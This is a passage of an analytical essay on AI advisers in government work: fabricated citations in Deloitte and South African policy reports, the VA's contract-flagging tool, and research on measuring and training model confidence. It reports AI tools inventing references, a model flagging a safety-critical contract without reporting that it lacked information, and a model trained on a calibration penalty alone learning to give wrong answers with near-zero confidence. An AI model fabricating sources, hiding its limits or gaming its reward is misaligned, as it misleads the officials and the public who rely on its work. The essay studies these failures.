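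The contract was worth A$440,000, or about US$290,000. Officials told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had repaid A$97,587, according to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). That is about 22% of the price, or roughly US$64,000. The news site iAfrica reports a refund of $290,000 out of $440,000, apparently mistaking the full price in US dollars for the refund.

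Deloitte also changed its explanation. In September it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with their training and the firm's policies. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), sent in October, its chief executive accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". If staff followed the process and still missed the errors, the process was too weak, but if they skipped it, the case is little evidence of how well it works.

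### Canada, South Africa and Western Australia

Deloitte's Canadian firm wrote a 526-page health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, a province short of nurses and doctors. The province paid just under C$1.6 million and released the plan in May 2025. Six months later a local news outlet, the *Independent*, reported that the plan cited nonexistent papers and credited real researchers with work they had not done. One of them, a nursing professor, had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). Deloitte said staff had used AI only to support a small number of citations, not to write the report. It promised to correct the citations and stood by its recommendations.

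South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy, which was published in the official gazette on 10 April 2026. At least six of its 67 sources were invented, according to a letter from the civil rights group Article One, cited by iAfrica. News24 also reported that some of the journals did not exist. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April and promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance. He called unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation", according to allAfrica's *Minister Announces Withdrawal of Draft AI Policy* (2026). This was an inference, and he did not say which system the drafters had used or for what.

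A third Deloitte case followed in November 2026. Western Australia had paid the firm A$166,000 to study a merger of three universities. Deloitte disclosed in the report that it had used AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. The report contained some invented references and a web address with a ChatGPT marker, according to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which summarises reporting by the Guardian.

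The report also contained wrong sums. For merging two of the universities in the high-cost scenario, it listed costs of $514 million and $145 million but gave the total as $399 million instead of $659 million. For merging all three in the low-cost scenario, it listed $396 million and $116 million but gave the total as $823 million instead of $512 million. The printed totals made the second option look twice as expensive as the first, when it was cheaper. It is unclear whether AI or a person made these mistakes. The state demanded a full refund and suspended Deloitte from most government work for three months, according to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*.

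### A court ruling on missing studies

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) invited applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. HHS now required every programme to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how the healthy body works. Two local governments and two non-profit groups sued, and one of their lawyers looked up the seven articles cited in support of the idea. She could not find five of them as cited: two appeared to be made up, and three resembled articles in other journals. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that one of those real articles was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but HHS had cited it on adolescents' decisions.

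The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Hennepin County v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) in August, eight weeks after the notices came out, and remarked that such references are "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The judge relied on the lawyer's account of the errors and did not find that AI had produced them, or identify a system or anyone who had used one. AI is a reasonable explanation for the papers that don't exist, but a careless person could also have put real articles in the wrong journals. The case is therefore only a suspected example of bad AI advice.

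The ruling is also preliminary. The court held that the policy was likely unlawful and barred HHS from applying it during the lawsuit, but did not restore the grants HHS had already cancelled. The citations were a small part of its reasoning, and it might have ruled the same way even if the seven citations had been accurate. It also found that key terms were too vague, that HHS had not explained its change of policy, and that the evidence did not support several requirements. HHS itself had acknowledged that there were almost no national standards for teaching body literacy.

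### What outsiders can check

In each of these cases, the people who prepared or approved the document missed errors that an outsider could find with a library catalogue. The check would have taken little work. If 6 of 67 sources are invented, someone who looks up 10 at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one invented source, and someone who looks up 20 has an 89% chance. Whether a book exists is an exoteric matter in Goldman's sense, so checking requires no knowledge of AI policy.

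Invented citations are therefore mostly a case of automation bias, and poor examples of errors that users could not have caught by checking.

Some errors in the use of sources are harder to find. According to The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte’s government-funded report written with AI*, Rudge contacted the press after realising that the Australian report used colleagues' books to support conclusions inconsistent with their work. A catalogue would show that a book exists, but only someone who has read it can tell that it doesn't support the claim. A poor policy judgement may be even harder to detect, because every source behind it can be real and relevant.

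Public cases will therefore over-represent the errors that are easiest to check. The size of this bias depends on how often people discover each kind:

ratio in public cases = true ratio × (chance of discovering an invented citation / chance of discovering a poor judgement).

Suppose 100 official reports contain invented citations and another 100 contain equally harmful errors of judgement. If outsiders discover and publicise 40 of the first kind and two of the second, invented citations will seem twenty times as common to the public, even though the two problems are equally common.

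Outsiders cannot check advice that a government keeps secret, which adds to the bias. Australia's information commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. The review shows how little the public can learn about the systems behind official decisions. It covered every kind of program, including simple calculators, so it does not measure the use of AI advisers.

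Errors can also last a long time inside an agency. iTnews' *Services Australia to document 40 years of business rules* describes a fault in Australia's pension system that began with an update in 2010, went uncorrected for a decade and led to A$19.8 million in overpayments. The system was not AI, but the agency had trained staff to trust the system's calculations and had given them little training in doing the sums by hand, so they struggled to notice its errors. An AI adviser would be at least as hard to check, because its users often have no calculation to repeat.

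### Marking contracts for cancellation

A tool used to review contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, is an example of poor judgement. In February 2025 President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then run by Elon Musk, assigned the VA's review to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government. He started on 17 March and used AI to help write the code, finishing a first version of the tool by the next day. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and a list of the contracts the tool had flagged, and showed them to experts in AI and government purchasing.

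The tool gave a language model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. The model first extracted details such as the contract's value, then decided whether the contract was "munchable", meaning the VA could cancel it. In a separate analysis of the instructions, ProPublica traced many of the errors to what the model was given.

| Task for the model | What it lacked | Result |
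|---|---|---|
| Find the contract's total value | Reliable figures, which public databases already held | It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands |
| Spare "direct patient care" | An account of what hospitals need to provide care | It flagged internet service and the upkeep of patient lifts |
| Flag work that VA staff could do | Knowledge of staffing and costs | It flagged more than 500 contracts for this reason |
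| Flag diversity programmes | A definition, and usually the relevant pages | It flagged very few |

The contract for patient lifts is the clearest example of a system that did not report its limits. The model marked every detail of the contract "not found", then assumed the work was administrative and flagged the contract anyway. The contract described the lifts as critical safety devices. An adviser that could abstain should have requested the rest of the document.

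Lavingia could not catch such errors, because he did not know how a hospital works either. His revisions may have made the problem worse. ProPublica found that the only clarifications based on past errors concerned contracts that the model had failed to flag. Correcting for missed contracts but not for wrongly flagged ones makes a system flag more contracts without necessarily making it better at identifying which ones matter.

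The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes but said he had passed the list to others for review. He also said he would never recommend simply following his code's output. A VA spokesman said staff, including contracting experts, reviewed every decision several times.

ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts the tool had flagged, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. This does not show that the tool caused the cancellations. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 of about 76,000 contracts, or 0.8%, so it would have ended about 16 of the 2,000 flagged contracts by chance even if it had ignored the tool. The true overlap may be far larger than two dozen, because the VA did not release a full list. ProPublica's examples also don't provide an error rate, since nobody independently judged a random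 sample of the contracts.

The VA had not disclosed AI's prominent role in choosing contracts to cut, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Lavingia had put a version of his code online, but reporters had to get the list of flagged contracts from a source. Without that leak, the cancelled contract for the gene-sequencing device would have looked like any other budget cut. ProPublica reported that two senators later asked the VA's inspector general to investigate.

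### Did Deloitte's findings survive?

Deloitte has maintained that the invented references did not affect its conclusions. In its Australian correction note, which the programmer Willison (2025) quotes, it said the changes "in no way impact or affect" the findings and recommendations. According to iAfrica, the White House had similarly described citations of nonexistent studies in a 2025 report on children's health as "formatting issues".

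The Australian evidence partly supports Deloitte. Deloitte's main task was to compare computer code with legislation and policy, so academic papers were not the main evidence. Deloitte says it used AI for the citations only after the review was complete. In both versions of the report, it found poor documentation and defects in the system it reviewed, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman separately found that some welfare penalties were unlawful.

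The first of Rudge's two objections was that nobody could trust the recommendations because AI had done the core analysis, which Deloitte had not disclosed in the first version. The complaint about disclosure is fair. But the employment department had approved the use of AI on the code, and Deloitte attributes the false citations to the other tools. An error in a footnote is only weak evidence of an error in the code analysis.

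His second, more damaging objection was that the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with five or more real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had not rested on any particular source. His remarks appear in Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*. They fit poorly with Deloitte's letter, which says that the team gave the AI a complete source list along with the draft citations. If every citation had a real source before the AI garbled it, Deloitte could have restored them one for one. Replacing one with several looks more like a search for support after the fact, although the firm may have wanted to strengthen the report.

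A claim can be true even if its source is fake. But if a tool supplies a reference for any claim, true or false, its references are not evidence that a claim is true. Readers who discover this should judge the claim as they would have without the citation, and they may still find it quite likely if the other evidence is good.

The recommendations hold up only if they still follow once every claim that depended on an invented source is removed. Deloitte and the department both said that they stood, but neither would have wanted to repeat the review, so an outside reviewer would have been more convincing. The invented quotation matters more than a nonexistent book because, as Rudge pointed out, the report was in effect an audit of whether the department obeyed the law. Deloitte also corrected its summary of that court case.

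The same defence is weaker in Newfoundland and Labrador, where Deloitte had used made-up papers to draw conclusions in cost-effectiveness analyses, according to the *Independent*. If an analysis takes a figure from a nonexistent study, someone needs to redo it without that figure before anyone can say that the result is unchanged. According to Stephens in *Deloitte’s AI Nightmare*, the report cited at least four such papers, along with real ones, to support recommendations on recruitment, financial incentives and virtual care. The real papers may be enough to support those recommendations, but correcting the citations would not show whether they are.

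American courts apply a stricter rule to government agencies. They judge a decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, and reject better reasons that its lawyers think of later. Under that rule, HHS could not defend its policy with seven good studies found after the lawsuit began. One practical argument for holding advisers to the same standard is that a minister who can't judge a policy directly has to rely on the reasons in the report. If the recommendation turns out to be right for other reasons, the minister still took a gamble by accepting it.

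### When AI might improve official work

Even an inaccurate tool could help an agency if people check its suggestions well. Lavingia argued that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in 30 days. If 1% of the VA's 76,000 contracts were wasteful, a tool that flagged 80% of those and 2% of the rest would flag 608 wasteful contracts and about 1,505 necessary ones. Most of its flags would be wrong, but reviewers would have about 2,100 contracts to read instead of 76,000.

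The result then depends on how many of the wrong flags the reviewers catch. If they catch 95%, they cancel about 75 necessary contracts. If they accept 80%, as the puzzle-solvers in Shaw and Nave's first experiment did with wrong advice, they cancel about 1,200. The VA's assurance that people reviewed every decision is therefore incomplete without knowing how often the reviewers overruled the tool and how often they were right to.

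VA staff may not always have had enough time. Before Lavingia arrived, employees sometimes had only hours to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to cancel, and one email limited their justification to 255 characters. It is unclear whether the same limits applied to his list. But these limits also mean that a fair test would compare the tool with the hurried review that would have happened without it, rather than with a careful expert who had unlimited time.

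The VA has reported benefits from automation in other work. It receives more than 2 million disability claims a year and takes an average of 130 days to decide one. In a March 2025 email obtained by ProPublica, a senior official wrote that a small pilot had allowed 3% of recent claims to be decided in less than 30 days, and proposed raising this to 30%. Faster decisions help veterans who are waiting for money, but the figure measures only speed, and wrongly refusing a claim within 30 days might do more harm than taking 130 days to approve it.

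To find out whether AI improves such decisions, an agency would have to track errors and compare error rates with and without it, as the study of the Nairobi clinics did for diagnosis and treatment. The VA's inspector general found that the department had given clinical staff AI chat tools without proper oversight and had limited ability to monitor mistakes, according to FedScoop. An agency in that position can't tell whether its tools help or do harm.

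Policy advice is harder to evaluate than a benefit claim, because its effects may take years to appear and nobody sees what would have happened under another policy. Forecasting contests avoid part of this difficulty because events show which forecasts were right. Some official tasks are also easier to test. In the Australian welfare review, for example, engineers could have compared a random sample of the system's rules with the code by hand and checked whether the AI tool reached the same results. This would have shown how far the department could trust the tool on the rest of the code. Deloitte's letter gives no accuracy figure for the tool.

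## Can a system be made to report its own limits?

The waterworks manager got no warning that the question was beyond the adviser's skill. Some researchers look for such a warning in signals that models already produce, and others train models to give one. Researchers can also have a model review the finished work, or use a record of past cases to turn a rough score into a list of answers with a known error rate. These methods all work on some cases, but most are weakest on unfamiliar ones, where a warning matters most.

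### Stated numbers and token probabilities

The simplest method is to ask the model to give a confidence score from 0 to 100 after its answer. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, using twelve models and 1,965 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. On average, the models gave 76.1% confidence when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. Even GPT-4o, one of the two most accurate, was only 5.4 points more confident when it was right, so a doctor would learn almost nothing from these scores about whether an answer was correct.

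The probabilities a model computes for each successive token, or piece of text, are a less visible measure of its confidence. If the answer is a single letter, using that letter's probability takes no extra work.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) compares the two measures in nine models, using 2,522 questions from the American medical licensing exam. The models typically stated more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.52 for the weakest model, Phi-3-Mini, and 0.68 for the strongest, GPT-4o. Token probabilities did better in all nine models, with AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.87 for the same two. When a model answered wrongly, it had often spread its probability over several answer letters, but its stated confidence did not reflect this.

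These models date from 2024, and token probabilities may have less of an advantage now, since GPT-5.5's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.82 on the MetaMedQA questions. Users can also see token probabilities only if the developer provides them. The study could not include Claude and Gemini because their developers did not provide them at the time.

Token probabilities become less useful when a model reasons at length before it answers. The reasoning has usually settled on an answer before the model writes it, so the final words get a high probability even if the reasoning was weak. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) found that token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, on mathematics problems for a small model trained to reason. If the waterworks adviser had reasoned from acidity to "the present dose will do", those words would probably have looked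 nearly certain.

Free-form answers cause a different problem, because the same advice can be worded in many ways. A model may assign a high total probability to one piece of advice but split it between "keep the dose" and "no change is needed", which makes its confidence look lower than it is.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Semantic entropy avoids the problem of wording by comparing what several answers mean. The developer asks the same question several times, with a setting that lets the model's answers vary. A second program then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is

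*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

added up over the groups. It is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they scatter. Suppose the manager's question, asked five times, produces two replies that say to keep the dose, one that says to raise it slightly, one that says to triple it and one that says to test the pipes first. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is about 1.9 bits. Each reply might sound certain by itself, but together they would show the manager that the adviser had no settled answer.

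*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested several measures of confidence on ten open models with 1,810 clinical questions. Semantic entropy, based on ten answers to each question, performed best overall. On questions from common specialties, its AUROCs for two reasoning models were 0.84 and 0.86, compared with 0.66 to 0.77 for two measures based on token probabilities.

Asking each question ten times takes about ten times as much computation, so the researchers also tried a method for the reasoning models that needs only one answer per question. They measured the length of the reasoning and counted its self-directed questions and uses of "Wait". A simple formula fitted to these three measures had AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.77. The reasoning therefore contained signs of doubt that a reader of the final answer would miss. However, they needed questions with known answers to fit the formula.

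Agreement between a model's answers does not reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that drew fifteen answers to each question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors on which the answers varied, but only 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for errors that the model repeated all fifteen times. It cannot do better than chance on repeated errors, because unanimous answers have an entropy of zero and no right answer can score lower. Larger models did not make fewer of these errors.

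Errors that a model repeats across samples may be common among the errors that matter most. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines answers that two small open models had given a probability of at least 95%. Agreement between samples was almost useless for finding errors among these answers, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.52. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 on questions about common misconceptions, which models learn from people and repeat with confidence. If the waterworks adviser had never learned that chloride attacks solder, all ten of its replies would probably have left it out, and their agreement would have wrongly suggested that the adviser knew the answer.

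### Combining the measures

Stated confidence and agreement can fail on different questions, so combining them might work better than using either alone. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean medical society. Four models each answered every case 20 times, using the images and a line or two of patient history. The combined score multiplies an answer's share of the 20 replies by the average confidence stated with it. An answer that appears 12 times with an average confidence of 80% scores 0.6 × 80 = 48. The table gives the AUROC of each measure.

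| Model | First stated number | Share of replies that agree | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The combined score was best for three of the models, but for Claude the first stated number did slightly better than using 20 replies. With only 94 cases, most of these differences could be chance. Gemini is the clear exception, because its stated number was nearly useless while the agreement among its replies was informative. A developer therefore can't assume that the best measure for one model will suit another.

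For Claude, the combined score cut the calibration error from 34 points to 19 but did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better. Multiplying a confidence by a share of replies can never raise it, which helps an overconfident model's calibration even if it lowers confidence in correct answers.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of working around a model's poor estimates, developers can train it to give better ones. Reasoning models usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which they attempt many problems and get a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The confidence they state has no effect on this reward. Damani and colleagues subtract a penalty based on the Brier score. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, then

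reward = *z* − (*q* − *z*)².

Suppose the waterworks adviser has a 50% chance of being right about the river. If it states 95% confidence, it gets 0.9975 when it is right and −0.9025 when it is wrong, or about 0.05 on average. If it states 50%, it gets 0.75 or −0.25, which averages 0.25. Under the ordinary reward it would average 0.5 whatever it stated. In general, an answer with a probability *p* of being right earns an average of

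*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model scores highest by reporting honestly. The first term grows with *p*, so the model still gains by finding the answer most likely to be right.

The reward for correctness is essential. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the Brier penalty alone, and its accuracy dropped to almost zero. The model had learned to give wrong answers with almost no confidence, which incurs almost no penalty. Kalai and colleagues had already pointed out that such a model would be perfectly calibrated.

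A milder version of the problem appears when the penalty counts double. An honest answer then earns *p*(2*p* − 1) on average, which is negative if *p* is below one half, so the model earns more by giving up on hard questions. On one set of questions, a model trained this way got 10% of the hard ones and 53% of the easy ones right, compared with 21% and 63% for a model trained for correctness alone. With equal weights, giving up never earns more than an honest answer. Tan and colleagues also prove that averaging Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong guesses over many thresholds gives a reward that encourages honesty, and one choice of weights gives exactly the reward above.

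Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs. On questions of the same kind, the model trained with the new reward had a calibration error of 3 points, compared with 37 after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0%. Telling the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only to 34 points.

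### Confidence in unfamiliar subjects

Training on one kind of question would do little for the waterworks if the improvement didn't carry over to other kinds. Two later studies also trained models on mathematics and tested them on other subjects. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trains the model to rate its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The reward discourages high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer and, when the answer is right, discourages a gap between the two ratings.

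*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines why such training often falls short. Before training, fewer than 5% of the answers from the three models studied came with a stated confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, so a model that hardly ever states 20% confidence has little chance to learn when 20% is right.

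They therefore added a stage before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. A right answer gets a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100%, and a wrong answer gets a target halfway between that rate and 0%. If the model succeeds 40% of the time, for example, the targets are 70% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones. The model then trains on equal numbers of answers at each target.

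This table shows results on subjects outside the training data. Each pair lists the figure for ordinary training first, then the figure for training with a confidence reward. The last row includes the preparatory stage.

| Study | Model | Trained on | Calibration error (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Questions on several paragraphs | 46 → 21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
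| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 49 → 25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 50 → 16 | 0.50 → 0.54 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 48 → 17 | 0.55 → 0.69 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 52 → 18 | 0.64 → 0.71 |

Calibration error fell by about half or more every time, so the training does carry over to new subjects. Discrimination improved much less. In the third row, the trained model got 47% of the questions right and had a Brier score of 0.26. It would have scored slightly better, 0.25, by stating 47% confidence in every answer. That model had mostly learned to be less confident about everything. The Qwen3-8B model in the fourth row scored 0.23, a little better than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating the same confidence every time.

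Without the preparatory stage, confidence also fell too little on harder problems. Wang and colleagues gave two sets of mathematics problems to a model trained with Damani's reward. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

All of these experiments used models with at most about 8 billion parameters, far smaller and weaker than the leading commercial ones. A larger model may contain more information about its own weaknesses that training could bring out, but these experiments didn't test that.

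### Asking a reviewer to find faults

A developer can also have a model check a finished answer. The reviewer's instructions matter, because a reviewer that looks for reasons to approve the work will usually find some. In software experiments, Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing copy of a model to look for bugs first, which reduced the calibration error from 42 points to 30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 for Claude Opus 4.5.

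One failed repair was supposed to add an identifier to a library website's search results. The ordinary reviewer saw a neat one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs read further, found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave the repair a 25% chance.

Such reviews cost 52 cents per repair instead of 23, and a cheaper method provides some of the benefit. For GPT-5.2-Codex, using a formula to adjust the ordinary estimates to match the results reduced the calibration error to 1 point. But the ordinary estimates barely distinguished good repairs from bad ones, so the adjusted estimates must have been close to the overall success rate for most repairs. They would correct a manager's general expectations without showing which repairs to distrust.

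The estimates were too high in every combination of reviewer and repairing model, so using a reviewer from another company did not remove the overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own repairs estimates 23 points higher than it gave another model's. Gemini 3 Pro did the opposite and rated GPT's repairs 19 points above its own.

Agreement between models is informative only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of the questions and are right on 98.8% of those. If instead both are wrong on the same 8% of the questions and each is wrong alone on another 2%, they agree on 96% but are right on only 91.7% of those, hardly better than the 90% that either model gets right alone. Only a fifth of each model's errors would show up as disagreements.

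The three models in the software experiments were closer to the second case. The traffic-light trial with physicians was closer to the first, because the researchers planted the errors in only one model's advice.

A fault-finding reviewer must also know enough to recognize a fault. The missing step in the library repair was in code the reviewer could read. But the waterworks adviser's calculation did not mention chloride, so a reviewer that did not already know how chloride affects solder could have checked every line and found nothing wrong.

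### Lists with a known error rate

The methods so far produce a score, but someone still has to set a threshold for it. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from past cases with known answers, with a mathematical guarantee. It gives the user a list of possible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

Suppose the waterworks has 99 past questions that played no part in the adviser's training. For each one, an engineer looks up the probability that the adviser gave to the right answer and subtracts it from 1 to get a score, which is low when the adviser favoured the right answer. The engineer sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold, because the target of 90% multiplied by (99 + 1) is 90.

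If the threshold is 0.8, the list for a new question contains every answer to which the adviser gives a probability of at least 20%. If it gives four answers probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, the list contains the first two.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new question's score together with the old ones. If the new question is of the same sort as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold and the right answer is on the list. The list therefore has at least a 90% chance of including the right answer, however poor the adviser is. A poor adviser produces longer lists, and one that could not tell four possible answers apart would usually have to list all of them. A user who knows no chemistry can still recognize a long list as a warning.

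The argument assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, in the sense that any order of the 100 cases was equally likely. If all 99 past questions were about wells, the guarantee does not cover a question about the river. The adviser might give the wrong answer, "keep the dose", a probability of 95%. The list would then contain only that answer, and the manager would see it with what looked like a 90% guarantee.

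Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose nine-tenths of the questions are familiar and the lists contain the right answer for 95% of them, but for only 45% of the rest. Overall coverage is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%.

The method's guarantee still holds, even though its lists miss the right answer on more than half of the unfamiliar questions. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of case would solve this, but it requires enough past cases of every kind and a way to tell which kind a new case is. A town changing its water source for the first time has no such past cases of its own.

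Testoni and Calixto tried a version of conformal prediction on clinical questions with three models of about 70 billion parameters, aiming for lists of answers that contained the right one 90% of the time. The lists did so 93.8% of the time for DeepSeek-R1, 90.1% for a model specialised in medicine, and 85.5% for Llama 3.1. Llama's lists were also the shortest, averaging 1.08 answers, which made its output look the most decisive even though it missed the target.

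The medical model met the target overall but reached only 86.2% on infectious diseases, compared with 92.4% in cardiology. Each specialty had at most 145 questions, so some of this difference may be due to chance. Still, the overall figure could have misled a doctor who used the model mainly for infections.

### What caution costs

Whichever signal a developer chooses, acting on it means withholding some answers or passing them to someone else, and some of those answers will be right. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* gives the figures needed to work out how many. For each model, the researchers found the token probability that best separated right answers from wrong ones. If the developer shows only the answers above that cut-off, 1,000 questions divide roughly as follows:

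| | GPT-4o | Phi-3-Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers shown | 703 | 249 |
| Wrong answers shown | 14 | 52 |
| Right answers withheld | 187 | 316 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 96 | 383 |

Without a cut-off, GPT-4o would give 110 wrong answers. The cut-off withholds 96 of them, but also 187 right answers, so about two-thirds of what it withholds is right. With its cut-off, Phi-3-Mini answers fewer than a third of the questions, and about a sixth of those answers are still wrong. These figures slightly overstate how well the cut-offs work, because the researchers chose each cut-off using the same questions on which they measured its effect.

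If a doctor takes over the 283 questions that GPT-4o leaves unanswered and gets 85% of them right, total errors fall from 110 to about 57. The doctor may do worse, since questions that are hard for the model may be hard for people too. If nobody takes over, withholding the answers is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about twice as much harm as a right one does good.

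## How can competence be established without trusting the system or the user?

An adviser's own output, or another model's reading of it, is least reliable as a warning when the case is unfamiliar, and the waterworks manager could not judge the answer either. Evidence of competence then has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from tests on cases with known answers, a scored record of predictions, a program that checks the output, or an opponent who argues the other side.

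### Tests on representative cases

Developers publish exam scores for almost every new model, but a good score is weak evidence of how well an adviser will do at a particular clinic or waterworks. Exam questions usually include all the relevant facts, but users often leave some out, as Bean and colleagues found with medical scenarios. The mix of familiar and unfamiliar cases may also differ between the exam and the workplace. The hypothetical adviser that is right on 97% of familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones would score 92.3% on an exam where a tenth of the questions are unfamiliar. In a town where half the cases are unfamiliar, it would be right only 73.5% of the time.

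An organisation can get better evidence from a silent trial. For weeks or months, the adviser receives the same information as the staff on every case as it arrives, and the software stores its answers out of sight. The staff decide as usual, so the adviser's mistakes harm no one. Afterwards, reviewers who don't know which answers came from the adviser compare both sets of answers with what happened, or with a careful expert judgement, and count the errors for each kind of case. Where the correct answer follows from known equations, they can calculate it by two independent methods, as Yang and Wang did for their mechanics problems.

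To save work, reviewers can concentrate on cases on which the adviser and the staff disagree, but they should also check a random sample of the agreements, because otherwise they would miss every error that both made. Outcomes can also mislead reviewers. If the staff treat a patient promptly, the emergency that the adviser predicted may never develop, and a correct warning will look like a false alarm. A silent trial also can't show what people will do with the advice once they see it. Testing that requires a further trial, like the one in the Nairobi clinics.

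### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a town wants to claim with 95% confidence that an adviser errs on fewer than 1% of cases. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing *n* cases in a row without an error would be 0.99ⁿ. The claim is justified once that chance is at most 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The town needs 299 cases without an error. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the error rate, which gives 300. If the adviser makes one error, the town needs 473 cases to support the same claim.

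Even a good adviser will often fail this test. One with a true error rate of 0.5% would make at least one error in 299 cases 78% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would do so 26% of the time. If an adviser makes a single error in 299 cases, the town can't yet make its claim, but the adviser may still meet the required error rate.

The cases must also be independent of one another and of the right kind. If a tenth of the 299 are unfamiliar, a test with no errors on those 30 or so cases shows only that the error rate on unfamiliar cases is below about 9.5%. The town would have to collect about 2,990 cases to get 299 unfamiliar ones. A town changing its water source for the first time has no such cases of its own, but it could use the records of other towns that have changed theirs.

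Large gaps in competence can be found with far fewer test cases. An adviser that gets half the river questions right has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering ten in a row correctly. Testing the waterworks adviser on ten old cases from towns that had switched to a river, with known lead results, would almost certainly have exposed its gap. A water chemist would have had to sort the cases by type, but one chemist could do this for every town that uses the adviser.

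Any such result applies only to the version tested, and Yang and Wang found that a model's results can shift within about a day without a change of name. An organisation that relies on a commercial service should therefore keep some of its test cases private and rerun them from time to time.

### The sepsis alarm

Hospitals had a painful lesson in the need for local testing before language models arrived. Hundreds of American hospitals installed a statistical model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, that uses each patient's record to estimate the risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a review, reports that an independent test published by Wong and colleagues in 2021 found an AUROC of only 0.63, worse than earlier reports had suggested.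 The model caught 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were right. For every 100 patients with sepsis, it missed 67 and raised about 242 false alarms (33/0.12 = 275 alerts, of which 33 were right).

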